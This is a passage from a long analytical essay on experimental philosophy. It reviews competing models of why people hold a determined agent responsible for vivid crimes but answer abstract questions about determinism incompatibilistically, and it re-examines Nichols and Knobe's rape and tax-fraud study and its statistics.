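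Studies with other methods have had mixed results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that 102 students answered ten moral dilemmas in which a harmful act would bring about a better result overall. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially traits involving weak emotion, were more willing to say that they would do the act, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology*, however, describes a repeated finding that people with more of these traits give less weight to moral norms when they respond to dilemmas. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that young offenders with many psychopathic traits show a broad range of abnormalities in moral reasoning that adults with such traits do not. It suggests that the adults' moral reasoning may have matured, or that they may have learned to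 give socially desirable answers.

If moral reasoning can mature in this way, emotion might matter more for learning to judge than for judging. People who go deaf as adults can still speak, even though children who cannot hear have great difficulty learning to. Similarly, children may need to feel distress at other people's pain to learn which acts are wrong, and may later apply what they have learned with little feeling. That would explain unusual judgements in people who have never had normal emotions, but it would not show that the students used their anger to judge Bill. None of these studies included questions about determinism, so they could support the idea that emotion is part of moral competence, but not the further claim that this competence is compatibilist.

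### Quick reactions and later reasons

Kimbrough relies more on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who proposed the social intuitionist model in 2001. In this model, people usually reach a moral verdict through a quick intuition, and conscious reasoning then supplies a justification. The model is "social" because people's reasons mostly affect other people, by changing their intuitions. Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemn them, citing the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminds people that the story excludes both, many stick to their verdict although they cannot give a reason.

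Critics have questioned both the example and the model. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that many participants don't believe the story's assurance that nobody will come to harm, in which case they do have a reason for their judgement. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt in 2003 that a quick reaction may result from earlier thought, and that people can change their reactions by choosing to look at a case differently. Turiel's account of children's judgements also leaves less to unexplained feeling, since he holds that a child thinks hitting is wrong because she sees that it hurts.

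Even if Haidt is right, his model supports affective competence less than Kimbrough suggests. Kimbrough takes it to count against the assumption that people apply any theory of responsibility when they judge. But Haidt claims that *conscious* reasoning seldom produces verdicts, and the incompatibilist theory in the performance error model is tacit, so people could apply it without noticing. The comparison with language supports this possibility. The man who ends his sentences with prepositions ignores his opinions about syntax, but most linguists think he follows many grammatical rules that he could not state. In the same way, a student could apply an incompatibilist rule to a tax cheat instantly and unconsciously, and feel only that it would be unfair to blame him.

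### Whether doubts about free will make people blame less

If abstract theory plays no part in blame, weakening people's belief in free will should leave their judgements of particular wrongdoers unchanged. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, tested this in four studies. In the first, 1,080 people online read 15 statements and rewrote them in their own words. Some people were given deterministic statements, such as that brain activity determines all behaviour, and the others were given neutral facts, for example about oceans. The deterministic statements reduced agreement with "I have free will" from 83 to 67 out of 100.

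Some participants then learned that another worker had taken 80 cents from a third, and rated how much they blamed the thief. Those who had read the deterministic statements blamed the thief about as much as the others did (d = 0.06, where 0.2 usually counts as small). Other groups decided how much to fine the thief, or had the chance to steal from someone themselves, and again the statements made no significant difference.

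In the second study, 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island judged someone who had behaved badly. Most of them first read one of six challenges to free will, including a description of determinism and the supercomputer story. None of the challenges significantly changed how much they blamed the person, and 92 per cent of all participants were certain that he had the capacity for choice. But each group had about 34 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of any one challenge.

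In the third study, 191 students read either the deterministic or the neutral statements, then watched a video in which a woman gained ten dollars at her partner's expense. In one version she chose to take the money, and in the other the roll of a die decided. Whether she had chosen accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in blame, compared with 1 per cent for which statements the students had read. In the fourth study, people read about an assault by someone whose free will was impaired to varying degrees, and their blame depended largely on how much capacity for choice they thought the attacker had. Monroe and colleagues conclude that people blame by considering a person's choices and constraints, and that the metaphysical question has little influence.

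Their result fits the wider literature. In 2022 researchers pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, that exposed participants to messages for or against free will. They measured effects as g, which can be read like d. Messages against free will weakened belief in it (g = -0.29) and strengthened belief in determinism (g = 0.17). Across the nine experiments on punishment, participants who had read such messages punished slightly less (g = -0.15), but the difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to zero when the researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to show large effects.

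The affective competence model predicts this result, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a shift of 0.29 in belief is small. Even if blame followed belief quite closely, the shift in blame would be smaller still, and nine experiments could easily miss it. Second, an incompatibilist theory is only about what would follow if determinism were true. After reading the deterministic statements, the average participant in Monroe and colleagues' first study still leaned clearly towards having free will, so an incompatibilist among them would have had little reason to stop blaming thieves. Students who read about Universe A, by contrast, have to suppose that determinism is true.

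The results about choice suggest that people blame by attending to the agent's choices, but they do not show that emotion turns this information into a verdict. A person could notice that a woman chose to take the money, and blame her for it, without feeling anything. An entirely unemotional process that handles particular cases would therefore also explain the results.

### Strawson's reactive attitudes

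The philosopher P. F. Strawson defended a related view in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He started his account of responsibility from what he called the reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment, gratitude, hurt and forgiveness with which people respond to the good or ill will others show them. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Strawson thought philosophers had gone wrong by looking instead for a metaphysical condition, such as the absence of determinism, that would make it right to hold people responsible.

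Strawson observed that people give up resentment for two main reasons. They may learn that the act did not show ill will, because the person slipped, did not know, or had no other choice. Or they may decide that they cannot treat the person as an ordinary member of the community, as with a small child or someone with a severe mental illness. Determinism provides neither reason, because its truth would not imply that nobody ever acts from contempt or that everybody is deranged. Strawson also thought that a theoretical conviction could not make people give up attitudes like resentment for good. If they could give them up, he thought, they would have to decide whether to do so by asking what life would be like without them.

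This is how the affective competence model explains why "his decision had to happen" does not excuse Bill. Bill's decision showed complete indifference to the lives of his wife and children, and it would have shown the same indifference whatever had caused it.

Nichols and Knobe point out, however, that the model is a much weaker claim than Strawson's. On this model, people who hold Bill responsible are correctly applying the system they normally use, but that system need not be a good one. Nichols and Knobe compare this with judgements of probability. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many psychologists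 think that people judge probability by something like resemblance, so the participants correctly applied a faulty criterion rather than misapplying a sound one. People might likewise be thorough compatibilists in practice and still be mistaken about responsibility.

McCormick (2013), in *Towards a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, argues that widely shared judgements about concrete cases that arouse strong emotion should have a privileged place in theories of responsibility. She draws an analogy with ethics, where moral philosophers treat some judgements as fixed points and would reject a theory which implied, say, that torturing a child for fun is permissible. If those judgements deserve this status, she argues, so do the judgements about responsibility. The analogy is weaker in Bill's case, because hardly anyone holds a general view that makes torturing a child permissible,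 whereas most people asked about Universe A in general gave an answer that implies Bill is not fully responsible.

### Why determinism would excuse a tax cheat and not a rapist

The main objection to the model comes from the experiment in which Nichols and Knobe compared a rape with a tax fraud. In Universe A, where human decisions are inevitable, 64 per cent said that the rapist could be fully responsible, compared with 23 per cent for the tax cheat. In Universe B, where decisions are not inevitable, most held both men responsible.

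If people judge by reacting to the act and checking whether it was intentional and unforced, it should not matter which universe the tax cheat lives in. He cheats on purpose in both, and nobody makes him do it. Yet participants were far more likely to excuse him in the deterministic universe. The difference cannot be explained by saying that tax fraud provokes too little emotion to produce a verdict of responsibility, because it provokes no more in Universe B, where most participants held him responsible. So when people feel little about a wrong, determinism seems to matter a great deal to their judgement, and defenders of a model that leaves determinism out of the normal process have to explain why.

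Nichols and Knobe consider the defence that a case as mild as tax fraud does not engage people's normal competence. They think this would be hard to establish, because blaming someone for cheating on his taxes looks like an everyday example of holding a person responsible. The performance error model easily explains why people judge the tax fraud and the rape differently, since only the rape is likely to appal them.

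### Excuses that work for a snail and not for a baby

Kimbrough argues that the pattern need not involve any error, since people normally accept excuses less readily as the wrong gets worse. He takes the point from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who wrote in 1956 that we may plead inadvertence for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby. "It had to happen" might be an excuse of the same kind, in which case people are applying their ordinary standards both when they accept it for a false tax return and when they reject it for a rape.

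This explanation is attractive and fits the finding by Clark and colleagues that people who see a crime as more severe also see it as more freely done. However, it depends on what sort of excuse determinism is. Inadvertence is a poor excuse for stepping on a baby because we expect people to watch their feet more carefully when a baby is on the floor, and the adult could have done so. Other excuses remove control altogether, and these seem to work for grave harms too. If a driver has an unforeseeable seizure and kills a child, most of us would pity him and not blame him. Nobody could tell him that he should have tried harder because the stakes were so high. Incompatibilists think determinism is like the seizure, and compatibilists disagree. Kimbrough has to assume that ordinary people treat determinism as a partial excuse, like carelessness, and nothing in the experiment shows that they do.

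Austin's example is also ambiguous. He concedes that the adult may really have trodden on the baby inadvertently, but argues that our standards don't allow the plea. So people might reject an excuse because offering it would be outrageous, even though it was a good one. That would explain why people reject determinism as an excuse for rape, but their answer would then be a poor guide to what they think about responsibility.

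An older result suggests that the tax cheat's mild offence does not fully explain the answers about him. Keeping a lost wallet is also a minor wrong, yet in Nahmias and colleagues' story about the twins, set in a deterministic world, most people blamed Fred for it. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments described determinism differently and asked different questions.

Kimbrough admits that his claim about excuses needs testing. He cites the psychologist Mark Alicke, who holds that emotional reactions to a bad outcome make people blame more. But Alicke thinks this often leads them to judge wrongly, so showing that people refuse excuses for grave wrongs would not settle whether this refusal should count as part of their competence. An experimenter would need to test whether people still endorse treating grave wrongs differently after comparing them side by side with lesser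 ones and thinking it over.

### Taxes, social order and the sources of theory

Kimbrough also suggests that tax fraud may not be a moral wrong in the relevant sense. If the government said that nobody had to pay taxes, it would be all right not to pay them, just as it is all right to wear pyjamas to school if the teacher allows it, whereas rape would be wrong whatever the government said. In earlier work, Nichols argued that core moral judgement combines rules against harm with an emotional response to suffering. On that account, the question about the tax cheat may not have engaged people's moral competence.

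Abolishing taxes, though, would make it permissible to keep one's money but not to lie on a tax return and leave others to pay one's share. Participants also seem to have regarded the fraud as a moral matter, since most of those who judged the tax cheat in Universe B said that he could be fully *morally* responsible. If they reached that answer by applying a theory because the case did not engage their emotions, people use theories to judge ordinary wrongs, which the affective competence model denies. Kimbrough does not press the point, and grants that Nichols and Knobe could probably get the same result with a minor but plainly moral wrong, such as stealing a tube of caulk or breaking a promise to attend a committee meeting.

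Kimbrough also argues from the purpose of moral judgement. Evolutionary theorists such as Richard Joyce think that it helps groups to cooperate by giving people an extra motive to behave well. Blame can do this even in a deterministic universe, because the prospect of blame would be one of the causes of what people do. People who let Bill off because his decision was inevitable would lose that benefit. Kimbrough concludes that people who hold Bill responsible are exercising their moral competence successfully, and that this matters more than whether their judgement agrees with a theory they happen to hold.

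The argument applies equally well to the tax cheat, however. Getting everyone to contribute to a common fund is a standard example of the cooperation problems that moral judgement is supposed to solve. If the function of blame determines which answers are errors, then the students who excused the tax cheat made the mistake, and Kimbrough remarks in a note that the error could just as well lie there. In that case, most participants misapplied their competence in a calm and simple case, and the model still needs an explanation of what went wrong.

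A judgement can also serve a social purpose without following the judge's own criteria. A village that punished a thief's whole family might have very little theft, but a villager who thought only the thief was guilty would not be applying her criteria when she joined in. And an incompatibilist criterion would do a community no harm as long as its members believed, like nearly all the students in Utah, that human decisions are not determined, because they would never excuse a wrongdoer on that basis. So even if evolution favoured people who blamed effectively, it would not have selected against such a criterion.

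Finally, Kimbrough doubts that the likely sources of people's abstract incompatibilist answers are reliable. People may be consulting their concept of responsibility, but concepts are hard to describe accurately. Someone who defines a chair as "a piece of furniture you sit on" is not committed to the view that sofas are chairs. In the same way, people may think of obvious cases of constraint, such as a threat at gunpoint, and generalise too far. They may also be repeating their culture's norms, or drawing a hasty conclusion from their experience that people in similar circumstances choose differently.

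Some of these doubts are weaker than others. Kimbrough wrote that anyone worried about cultural norms would at least need evidence that incompatibilist theories occur across cultures. Sarkissian and colleagues' survey provides some evidence of this among students. The worry about hasty conclusions mainly concerns the belief that our universe is like Universe B. People could be wrong about that and still be right that nobody would be responsible in Universe A.

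The comparison with chairs is more serious, because it explains how competent people could give a bad general answer. It also implies that they should correct themselves when they consider a particular case, as the student does when someone mentions sofas. Many people seem to correct themselves when they read about Bill. But the tax cheat is also a particular case, and most participants judged him as the general answer implies.

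## The concrete competence model, in which only particular cases engage the ordinary process

On the concrete competence model, people judge responsibility through an unemotional process that works only on a particular person and a particular act. The strong feelings that Bill's crime arouses may therefore have no influence on how people judge him. The students who read the story of the fire could judge Bill as they would judge anybody else, but a question about everyone in Universe A describes no particular person or act, so people have to answer it from a theory.

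Nichols and Knobe do not explain why the process should have this limit. But in the version they develop, the process is an innate module that needs certain facts about an agent before it can produce a verdict, which makes the limit easy to understand.

### What a responsibility module would take into account

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that some mental processes, such as seeing and understanding speech, rely on modules that work quickly and automatically on a narrow range of information. Others later suggested that parts of moral judgement work similarly, though Nichols and Knobe knew of nobody who had proposed a module for responsibility.

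Suppose a student reads that Bill set up a device to burn down his house with his family inside. Her module receives a few facts, such as that Bill is human and knew what he was doing, and produces the verdict that he is responsible. She finds this obvious before she has reasoned about it. Most of her other beliefs cannot affect the module, including her theory that determinism rules out responsibility and perhaps her belief that Bill lives in a deterministic universe.

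The module may lack both of these beliefs or only the theory. If it lacks only the theory, it receives the information that Bill's decision had to happen but has no rule that makes this matter. If it also lacks the belief about Bill's universe, even a vivid description of determinism could not change its verdict. Either way, the student can sincerely think that nobody in Universe A is responsible and still find it obvious that Bill is, because she never applied her theory to him, not because she misapplied it.

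A 2006 experiment by Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley suggests further inputs. Participants read about a man whose kidnappers give him a drag that makes it impossible to disobey, and then order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along than if he was reluctant, but gave fairly low ratings in both cases. A module that produced these judgements would need information about what the man wanted and whether something had taken control of him. Bill did what he wanted, and nothing had taken control of him.

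If the model is right, people should give compatibilist answers about any particular act, whether it is a murder or a walk in the park, and incompatibilist answers only to general questions. People with blunted emotions should answer much like everyone else. As on the affective competence model, people's opinions about determinism should have little effect on how they treat wrongdoers. This last prediction fits research from the 1980s in which Wayne Viney and colleagues found that college students they classed as determinists were no less punitive than the others. However, Nichols and Knobe warn that the test for determinists was too loose, so the group may have included people who did not believe in determinism.

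### An illusion, or knowledge that conscious thought lacks

Nichols and Knobe suggest that Bill's responsibility might be a "moral illusion" like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length have arrowheads that point outwards on one and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has just measured both. Vision is fast partly because it leaves out a great deal of information, including the viewer's measurements. Similarly, people might have a sophisticated theory about determinism and responsibility, while a module with no access to that theory keeps producing the verdict that Bill is to blame. The theory would then be the better guide, and people's answers about Bill would not support compatibilism.

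Grammar suggests the opposite conclusion, since speakers follow many rules they cannot state. If the module likewise contains knowledge that conscious thought lacks, people who reason about Universe A in general lack their best source of information, and their abstract answers are the ones to distrust.

Nichols and Knobe do not choose between these readings, but they give a reason, drawn from research on intentional action, to doubt the comparison with grammar. When a company chairman approves a plan only for the profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment, most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the plan will help the environment instead, most deny that he helped it intentionally. Some researchers attribute these judgements to a module, and usually take this to vindicate them. But a module for intentional action might well have information about whether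 the outcome is good or bad, whereas a responsibility module probably has none about determinism. It would therefore reach its verdict on Bill without considering whether determinism matters.

A compatibilist could reply that the module also lacks information about the colour of Bill's shoes, which nobody considers a defect. Leaving out a fact is a defect only if the fact is relevant, and philosophers disagree about whether determinism is relevant to responsibility. Discovering a module would not settle that disagreement.

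The comparison with the illusion also has a weakness. People who have measured the lines say that they look unequal but are equal. Most of the students, however, said that Bill was responsible, not merely that he seemed so, although they had just read that every decision in Universe A had to happen. Perhaps they had not consulted their theory, and so had not yet "measured" the case. But when Nichols and Knobe pointed out the conflict to a small group, about half still held Bill responsible. They seem to have trusted their reaction to the case more than the theory, as speakers trust their ear over a rule in a grammar book.

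### Separate systems for abstract and concrete thought

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed in 2008 that people think about abstract and concrete questions with different systems. He called conflicts like the one between the answers about Universe A and the answers about Bill "abstract/concrete paradoxes", and explained them using the distinction between semantic memory, which holds general facts such as that Paris is the capital of France, and episodic memory, which holds experiences such as one's first day at school. On his account, a general question makes people think in sentences and apply rules, one of which is that nobody is responsible for an act that earlier events made inevitable. That rule works well enough in daily life, where it excuses a man who knocks over a vase because somebody pushed him. A particular case makes people imagine an episode instead, and the rule then has less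 influence.

This account does not require emotion, so the same conflict should occur on topics unrelated to wrongdoing. Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in a pilot study about knowledge. He asked some participants whether someone could know that a claim is correct without being able to give any good reason to believe it. He asked others whether they could know that the woman they believe to be their mother really is their mother if they could give no good reason to believe it. Significantly more people said yes to the question about their mother.

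Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, doubt that the pilot study excludes emotion, since most people would find it upsetting to wonder whether their mother is really their mother. The question about the mother was also about the participant, while the general question was about an unspecified person. They predict that the difference would disappear if the question were about something dull, such as whether an object is a chair. Without that experiment, which would be easy to run, the pilot study is weak evidence for separate systems.

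They also argue that concreteness alone cannot make people blame more. A story that describes in great detail how a woman butters her bread will not make her seem more responsible than a man whom another story simply calls a murderer. This example is weaker evidence against Sinnott-Armstrong's account than it looks, because it changes the act as well as the amount of detail. His account concerns how people think about the same kind of act when a question presents it abstractly or concretely.

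Their other objection, that a concrete question need not produce a concrete way of thinking, is harder to answer. A mental representation need not share the features of what it represents, just as a thought about something red is not itself red. Sinnott-Armstrong does not explain why a concrete question should produce concrete thinking, or why concrete thinking should lead to more blame. If the explanation is that vivid episodes arouse stronger feelings, his theory becomes a theory about emotion, and if it is that people hold some extra belief about the particular case, the two systems are unnecessary.

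Mandelbaum and Ripley think a modular theory would face a similar problem, because something must direct concrete cases to the module. But the problem has a simple answer for the module that Nichols and Knobe describe. That module needs information about an agent and an act, which a question about whether anyone could be responsible does not provide.

### The belief that someone must be responsible

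Mandelbaum and Ripley's own proposal is that people unconsciously believe that whenever a norm is broken, some agent is responsible. This explanation, which they call "Norm Broken, Agent Responsible", needs neither a module nor two systems. They use "norm" for almost any expectation about how things should go, so murder and wearing a clown suit to a business meeting both break norms.

The rest of the explanation comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. A student who reads about Universe A concludes that nobody there is responsible, since Mandelbaum and Ripley assume that people start out as incompatibilists. She then learns that Bill has killed his family, a glaring breach of a norm, and she also believes that somebody must be responsible for such a breach. She relies on this belief about norms every day and hardly ever thinks about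 determinism, so she removes the conflict by giving up her incompatibilism and holds Bill responsible. The general question mentions no breach of a norm, so students who answer it have no conflict to remove.

Their theory would also explain why people say that a car that won't start on a cold morning is in a bad mood, although nobody attributes good intentions to a car that does start. Something has gone wrong, and with no one else to hold responsible, the driver treats the car as an agent.

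De Brigard, Mandelbaum and Ripley (2009) found a similar pattern. Participants rated how responsible a man called Dennis was for behaviour caused by a neurological condition. In one version the condition had made him "behave in certain ways", and in the other it had made him rape women. Participants held him significantly more responsible in the second version. Both versions named a particular man, so naming one was evidently not enough to produce the higher ratings. The module could still explain the result, since only the second version described a specific act, but anger could explain it too, because that act was rape.

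Although the theory does not require anger, it resembles the performance error model more than the concrete competence model. On this theory, people abandon an incompatibilist belief under pressure from a wish to avoid discomfort. On the concrete competence model there is no such pressure, because the module never receives the belief that would conflict with its verdict.

The experiments about Universe A do not fit the theory especially well. Cheating on taxes breaks a norm, and Mandelbaum and Ripley expect people to hold the cheat responsible, though less so than the rapist. They write that Nichols and Knobe observed this, but most participants denied that the tax cheat in Universe A could be fully responsible. Jogging breaks no norm, yet most participants said that Jeremy Hall jogged of his own free will.

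Mandelbaum and Ripley suggest testing their theory by timing people, since answering a concrete question should take longer if people have to remove a conflict first. They expect the theory of separate systems to predict the opposite, because abstract questions are harder. But they concede in a note that Sinnott-Armstrong also expects slower answers to concrete questions, because he thinks people consider more details when thinking about a particular case. Slower answers to concrete questions would therefore not show which theory is right.

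### Psychological distance and legal cases

According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that seem far away. Someone may think of moving house as starting a new life when the move is a year away, and as packing boxes the day before. Experimenters can therefore vary distance to change how abstractly people think, without changing the question. Weigel (2011) used the theory in *Distance, Anger, Freedom* to study compatibilist and incompatibilist answers. Her experiments indicated that abstract thinking changes people's answers, but not always in the same direction, and she concluded that people have intuitions of both kinds. These mixed results count against a simple version of the concrete competence model, on which abstract thinking should always favour incompatibilist answers.

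Distance has a fairly small effect on how abstractly people think. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* reports a large pre-registered experiment in which people who imagined the distant future preferred more abstract descriptions of actions than people who imagined the near future (d = 0.28). The effects of distance on moral judgement are disputed. A 2008 study found that people judged distant acts more extremely than near ones, whereas four experiments in Gong and Medin's *Construal levels and moral judgment* (2012) found that concrete thinking made moral judgements more extreme. Gong and Medin's result agrees better with the harsh judgements of Bill, though it does not concern determinism.

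A similar contrast often arises in law, where a court may consider a rule in general or apply it to one person. In *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (2020), Noel Struchiner and colleagues gave laypeople, law students and judges in Brazil the same legal problems at three levels of concreteness. In one problem, the state pays only for medicines on an official list unless the health minister makes an exception. Some participants judged whether courts should, in general, overturn the minister's refusals when patients need the medicine. Others judged the case of an anonymous woman who could not afford her treatment, and a third group also learned her name, age, home town and illness. Both laypeople and professional judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the general question and the particular case.

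Researchers repeated the study in Poland, where judges have a reputation for following the letter of the law, with 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 students of other subjects. Across four legal problems, an estimated 36 per cent wanted the court to step in when asked the general question, 44 per cent when given the anonymous case and 48 per cent when given the case with personal details. Most of the increase came between the general question and the anonymous case, as expected if the process requires a particular individual but not a name. Legal training did not reduce the effect. For the judges alone, however, the difference between the general question and the most detailed case was not statistically significant.

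The legal results show that concreteness can change judgements about topics other than blame, but the change was much smaller than in Utah, where the two conditions differed by 58 percentage points. Struchiner and colleagues found the largest differences among people strongly disposed to empathy, which suggests that people partly judge particular cases by how they feel about the person. In the Polish study, however, more empathetic participants were somewhat more likely to favour the individual whatever the level of concreteness, so empathy did not clearly explain the gap there.

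Some critics doubt that such experiments all study the same thing. The legal scholar Luís Matricardi argues in *Verdadeiras exceções* ("True exceptions") that legal researchers fail to distinguish at least three phenomena that fit their definition of the paradox. Reuter (2012), in *The Abstract/Concrete Paradox in Moral Psychology*, makes a similar complaint about the moral studies and concludes that the conflict between people's intuitions is often only apparent.

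The complaint seems fair, because researchers have used "concrete" for questions that describe an act, name a person, add detail or concern our own world. A module would respond to only some of these. In an experiment by Adina Roskies and Nichols, for example, people held the inhabitants of a deterministic universe more responsible when the universe was ours than when it was an alternative one. Neither question described a particular act, so the module would not have been engaged, and something else must explain the difference.

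### Free will "no matter what" and the magic book

A module that ignores determinism may ignore other things too. Feltz and Millan (2015), in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*, argue that many people who give compatibilist answers would grant free will in almost any circumstances. Compatibilists, by contrast, think that responsibility requires a certain kind of control over one's actions. Feltz and Millan therefore told participants about fatalistic worlds, in which an act will happen whatever comes before it. For example, a man who buys medicine because he is ill might not have bought it in a deterministic world if he had stayed well, but in a fatalistic world he would have bought it anyway.

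One of Feltz and Millan's stories concerned a book in which everyone's decisions are written lifetimes in advance and come true regardless of people's thoughts, desires and plans. The book says that John will kill his wife, and he kills her so that he can marry his lover. Across five studies, participants were less willing to attribute free will and responsibility in fatalistic stories than in deterministic ones, but between 30 and 50 per cent still did so. These people also gave much stronger compatibilist answers about determinism than other participants. Feltz and Millan concluded that many apparent compatibilists are not really compatibilists.

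Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, reply that a compatibilist can reasonably hold John responsible. They use an example from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a learner driver turns left while his instructor sits beside him with a second set of controls. If the learner had tried to do anything else, the instructor would have turned the car left. So the car was bound to go left, but the learner still steered it. Similarly, the book made it inevitable that John would kill his wife, but the story says he did it to marry his lover, so he may have acted on his own reasons.

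To test this, Andow and Cova gave 89 people online both the book story, about John, and the deterministic story of Bill's fire. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether the killer acted freely and was responsible, and whether what he wanted, believed and decided had any effect on what he did. The average rating for freedom and responsibility was 4.6 for Bill and 3.3 for John. About 31 per cent thought John was free and responsible, but most of these also thought his wants and decisions affected what he did. Only 9 per cent thought he was free and responsible and that his wants and decisions had no effect.

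Their second study changed the book into a magic one that forces people to act against their will. Deep down, John does not want to kill his wife or marry his neighbour, but he does both because the book says he will. Of 86 participants, 73 per cent denied that he was free and responsible and agreed that his mind had no effect on what he did. Only 5.8 per cent held him free and responsible while agreeing that his mind had no effect, and at most 14 per cent held him free and responsible on any reading of the story. So most people do excuse someone when the story makes clear that he was forced to act.

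These results count strongly against the idea that people grant free will no matter what, though the phrase "deep down" may also have influenced the ratings by suggesting that the murder did not reflect John's true self. People were less ready to excuse John from responsibility than to deny that he acted freely, giving him an average rating of 3.2 for moral responsibility and 1.9 for acting of his own free will. Some participants seem to have thought that a man who killed his wife must bear some blame even if he did not act freely.

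A module could easily pass this test. It would need information about whether the agent wanted to act and whether something forced him, which is much like information about whether he knew what he was doing. It could therefore lead people to excuse John when the magic book forces him and blame Bill in Universe A, without any information about determinism. The test would count against a module that took no account of control, but such a module is implausible because people routinely excuse those who act under force.

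The results also do not show that people have a module, because someone who consciously believed that people are responsible whenever they act on their own reasons would give the same answers. To test whether information about determinism affects the process, an experimenter has to change only whether the agent's decision was inevitable, and keep his wants, knowledge and freedom from force the same.

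### Ordinary acts and lesser wrongs

The jogging result is the best evidence for the concrete competence model, since Jeremy Hall's run can hardly have made anyone angry. But participants judged only whether he ran of his own free will, and they may have done so without using their process for judging responsibility.

Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) had participants read about Erta, a deterministic world, and rate on a six-point scale either whether Ertans in general should be held responsible for their decisions, or whether one Ertan, Smit, should be held responsible for his. Smit either killed his wife to marry his lover or gave a large sum to an orphanage. Participants held Smit significantly more responsible for the murder than Ertans in general for their decisions. They also gave him higher ratings for the donation, but not significantly so. On the concrete competence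 model, both particular acts should have raised the ratings. A larger study might have found that the donation raised them too, but the murder would still have raised them by significantly more.

The difference between the tax cheat and the rapist in Universe A is a more serious problem, because both questions described one man and one deliberate act. A module that was more lenient towards lesser wrongs would not explain the difference, because it should be just as lenient in Universe B, where most people held the tax cheat responsible. The module would also have to take determinism into account, and then it could not contradict people's theory in the way the model requires.

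Saying that tax fraud is too mild to engage the module does not help much either, because jogging is milder still and most participants did not deny that Jeremy had free will. Asking whether a man in Universe A is fully responsible for going jogging would be a fairer test than comparing the two experiments, since the concrete competence model implies that most people would say yes.

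## The rape and tax-fraud experiment and its replications

Nichols and Knobe compared a rape with a tax fraud to find out whether emotion or concreteness had led people to answer differently about Bill's fire than they did to the abstract question. Every question concerned one man and one act. The results gave the performance error model its strongest support, but other researchers have had trouble replicating them.

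### Two crimes in two universes

The students again read about the deterministic Universe A and the indeterministic Universe B and said which was more like ours. Some then read that Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, and others that Mark arranges to cheat on his taxes, as each man had done many times before. The man lived in Universe A for half the students in each group and in Universe B for the other half. Each student then said whether it was possible that the man was fully morally responsible.

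Nichols and Knobe expected the rape to arouse strong emotion and the tax fraud very little. The answers about Universe B serve as a check, because if students had denied that Mark could be responsible even there, it would be unclear whether students asked about Universe A excused him because of determinism or because they thought tax fraud trivial.

The three models make these predictions about how many students will say that the man could be fully responsible:

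| Case | Performance error | Affective competence | Concrete competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape, Universe A | Most, because emotion interferes | Most | Most |
| Tax fraud, Universe A | Few | As many as in Universe B | Most |
| Rape, Universe B | Most | Most | Most |
| Tax fraud, Universe B | Most | Most, or somewhat fewer than for rape | Most |

The performance error model predicts that students will excuse Mark in Universe A but not Mark in Universe B or Bill in either universe. The affective competence model predicts that they will judge Mark the same way in both universes, though they may react less strongly to him than to Bill. The concrete competence model predicts that they will hold both men responsible in both universes. The models differ mainly in their predictions about Mark in Universe A.

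### What the students answered

| Case | "Yes" in Universe B | "Yes" in Universe A | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill rapes a stranger | 95% | 64% | 31 points |
| Mark cheats on his taxes | 89% | 23% | 66 points |

Determinism lowered the share of students who thought the man could be fully responsible, and the drop was more than twice as large for tax fraud as for rape.

Nichols and Knobe checked three of these differences with a chi-square test, which gives a higher value the further the answers depart from what chance would usually produce. The difference between Bill and Mark in Universe A gave 8.07 among 44 students, and chance would produce a value that high less than one time in a hundred. The difference between the universes gave 7.20 for Bill and 26.49 for Mark, with 45 students in each comparison. Nichols and Knobe did not report a test of whether determinism affected the answers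 about Mark more than those about Bill. A rough calculation from the percentages puts the fall for Mark at 35 points more than the fall for Bill, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way, so the data only just support a larger effect for Mark.

Nichols and Knobe excluded from their tests the few students who thought our universe was like Universe A. They had decided on this beforehand because they suspected that believing in determinism makes people more compatibilist. The exclusion probably made the answers about Universe A a little more incompatibilist, but there is no obvious reason why it should have affected one crime more than the other. It may also explain why the published chi-square value for Mark is 26.49, when a fall from 89 to 23 per cent among 45 students cannot give a value much above 20. The percentages may include the excluded students, in which case the contrast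 among the remaining students was even sharper.

The samples were small. If the 44 students in Universe A were divided equally between the two crimes, about 5 out of 22 said that Mark could be fully responsible, and 14 out of 22 said that Bill could. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 10 to 43 per cent for Mark and from 43 to 80 per cent for Bill. The 41-point difference could be as small as 12 points or as large as 62.

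Yes-or-no answers may also exaggerate the contrast. Nearly everyone held both men responsible in Universe B, so the question could not show whether students found Bill's responsibility clearer than Mark's. If they did, many might still say yes about Bill but switch to no about Mark, even if determinism weakened both judgements equally. If the underlying judgements follow a bell curve, the percentages imply that determinism lowered them by about 2.0 standard deviations for Mark and 1.3 for Bill, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ. The fall is still larger for Mark, but the contrast is less striking than 66 percentage points against 31. The figure for Bill also depends heavily on the one or two students who said that he could not be fully responsible in Universe B.

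### From the answers to an error

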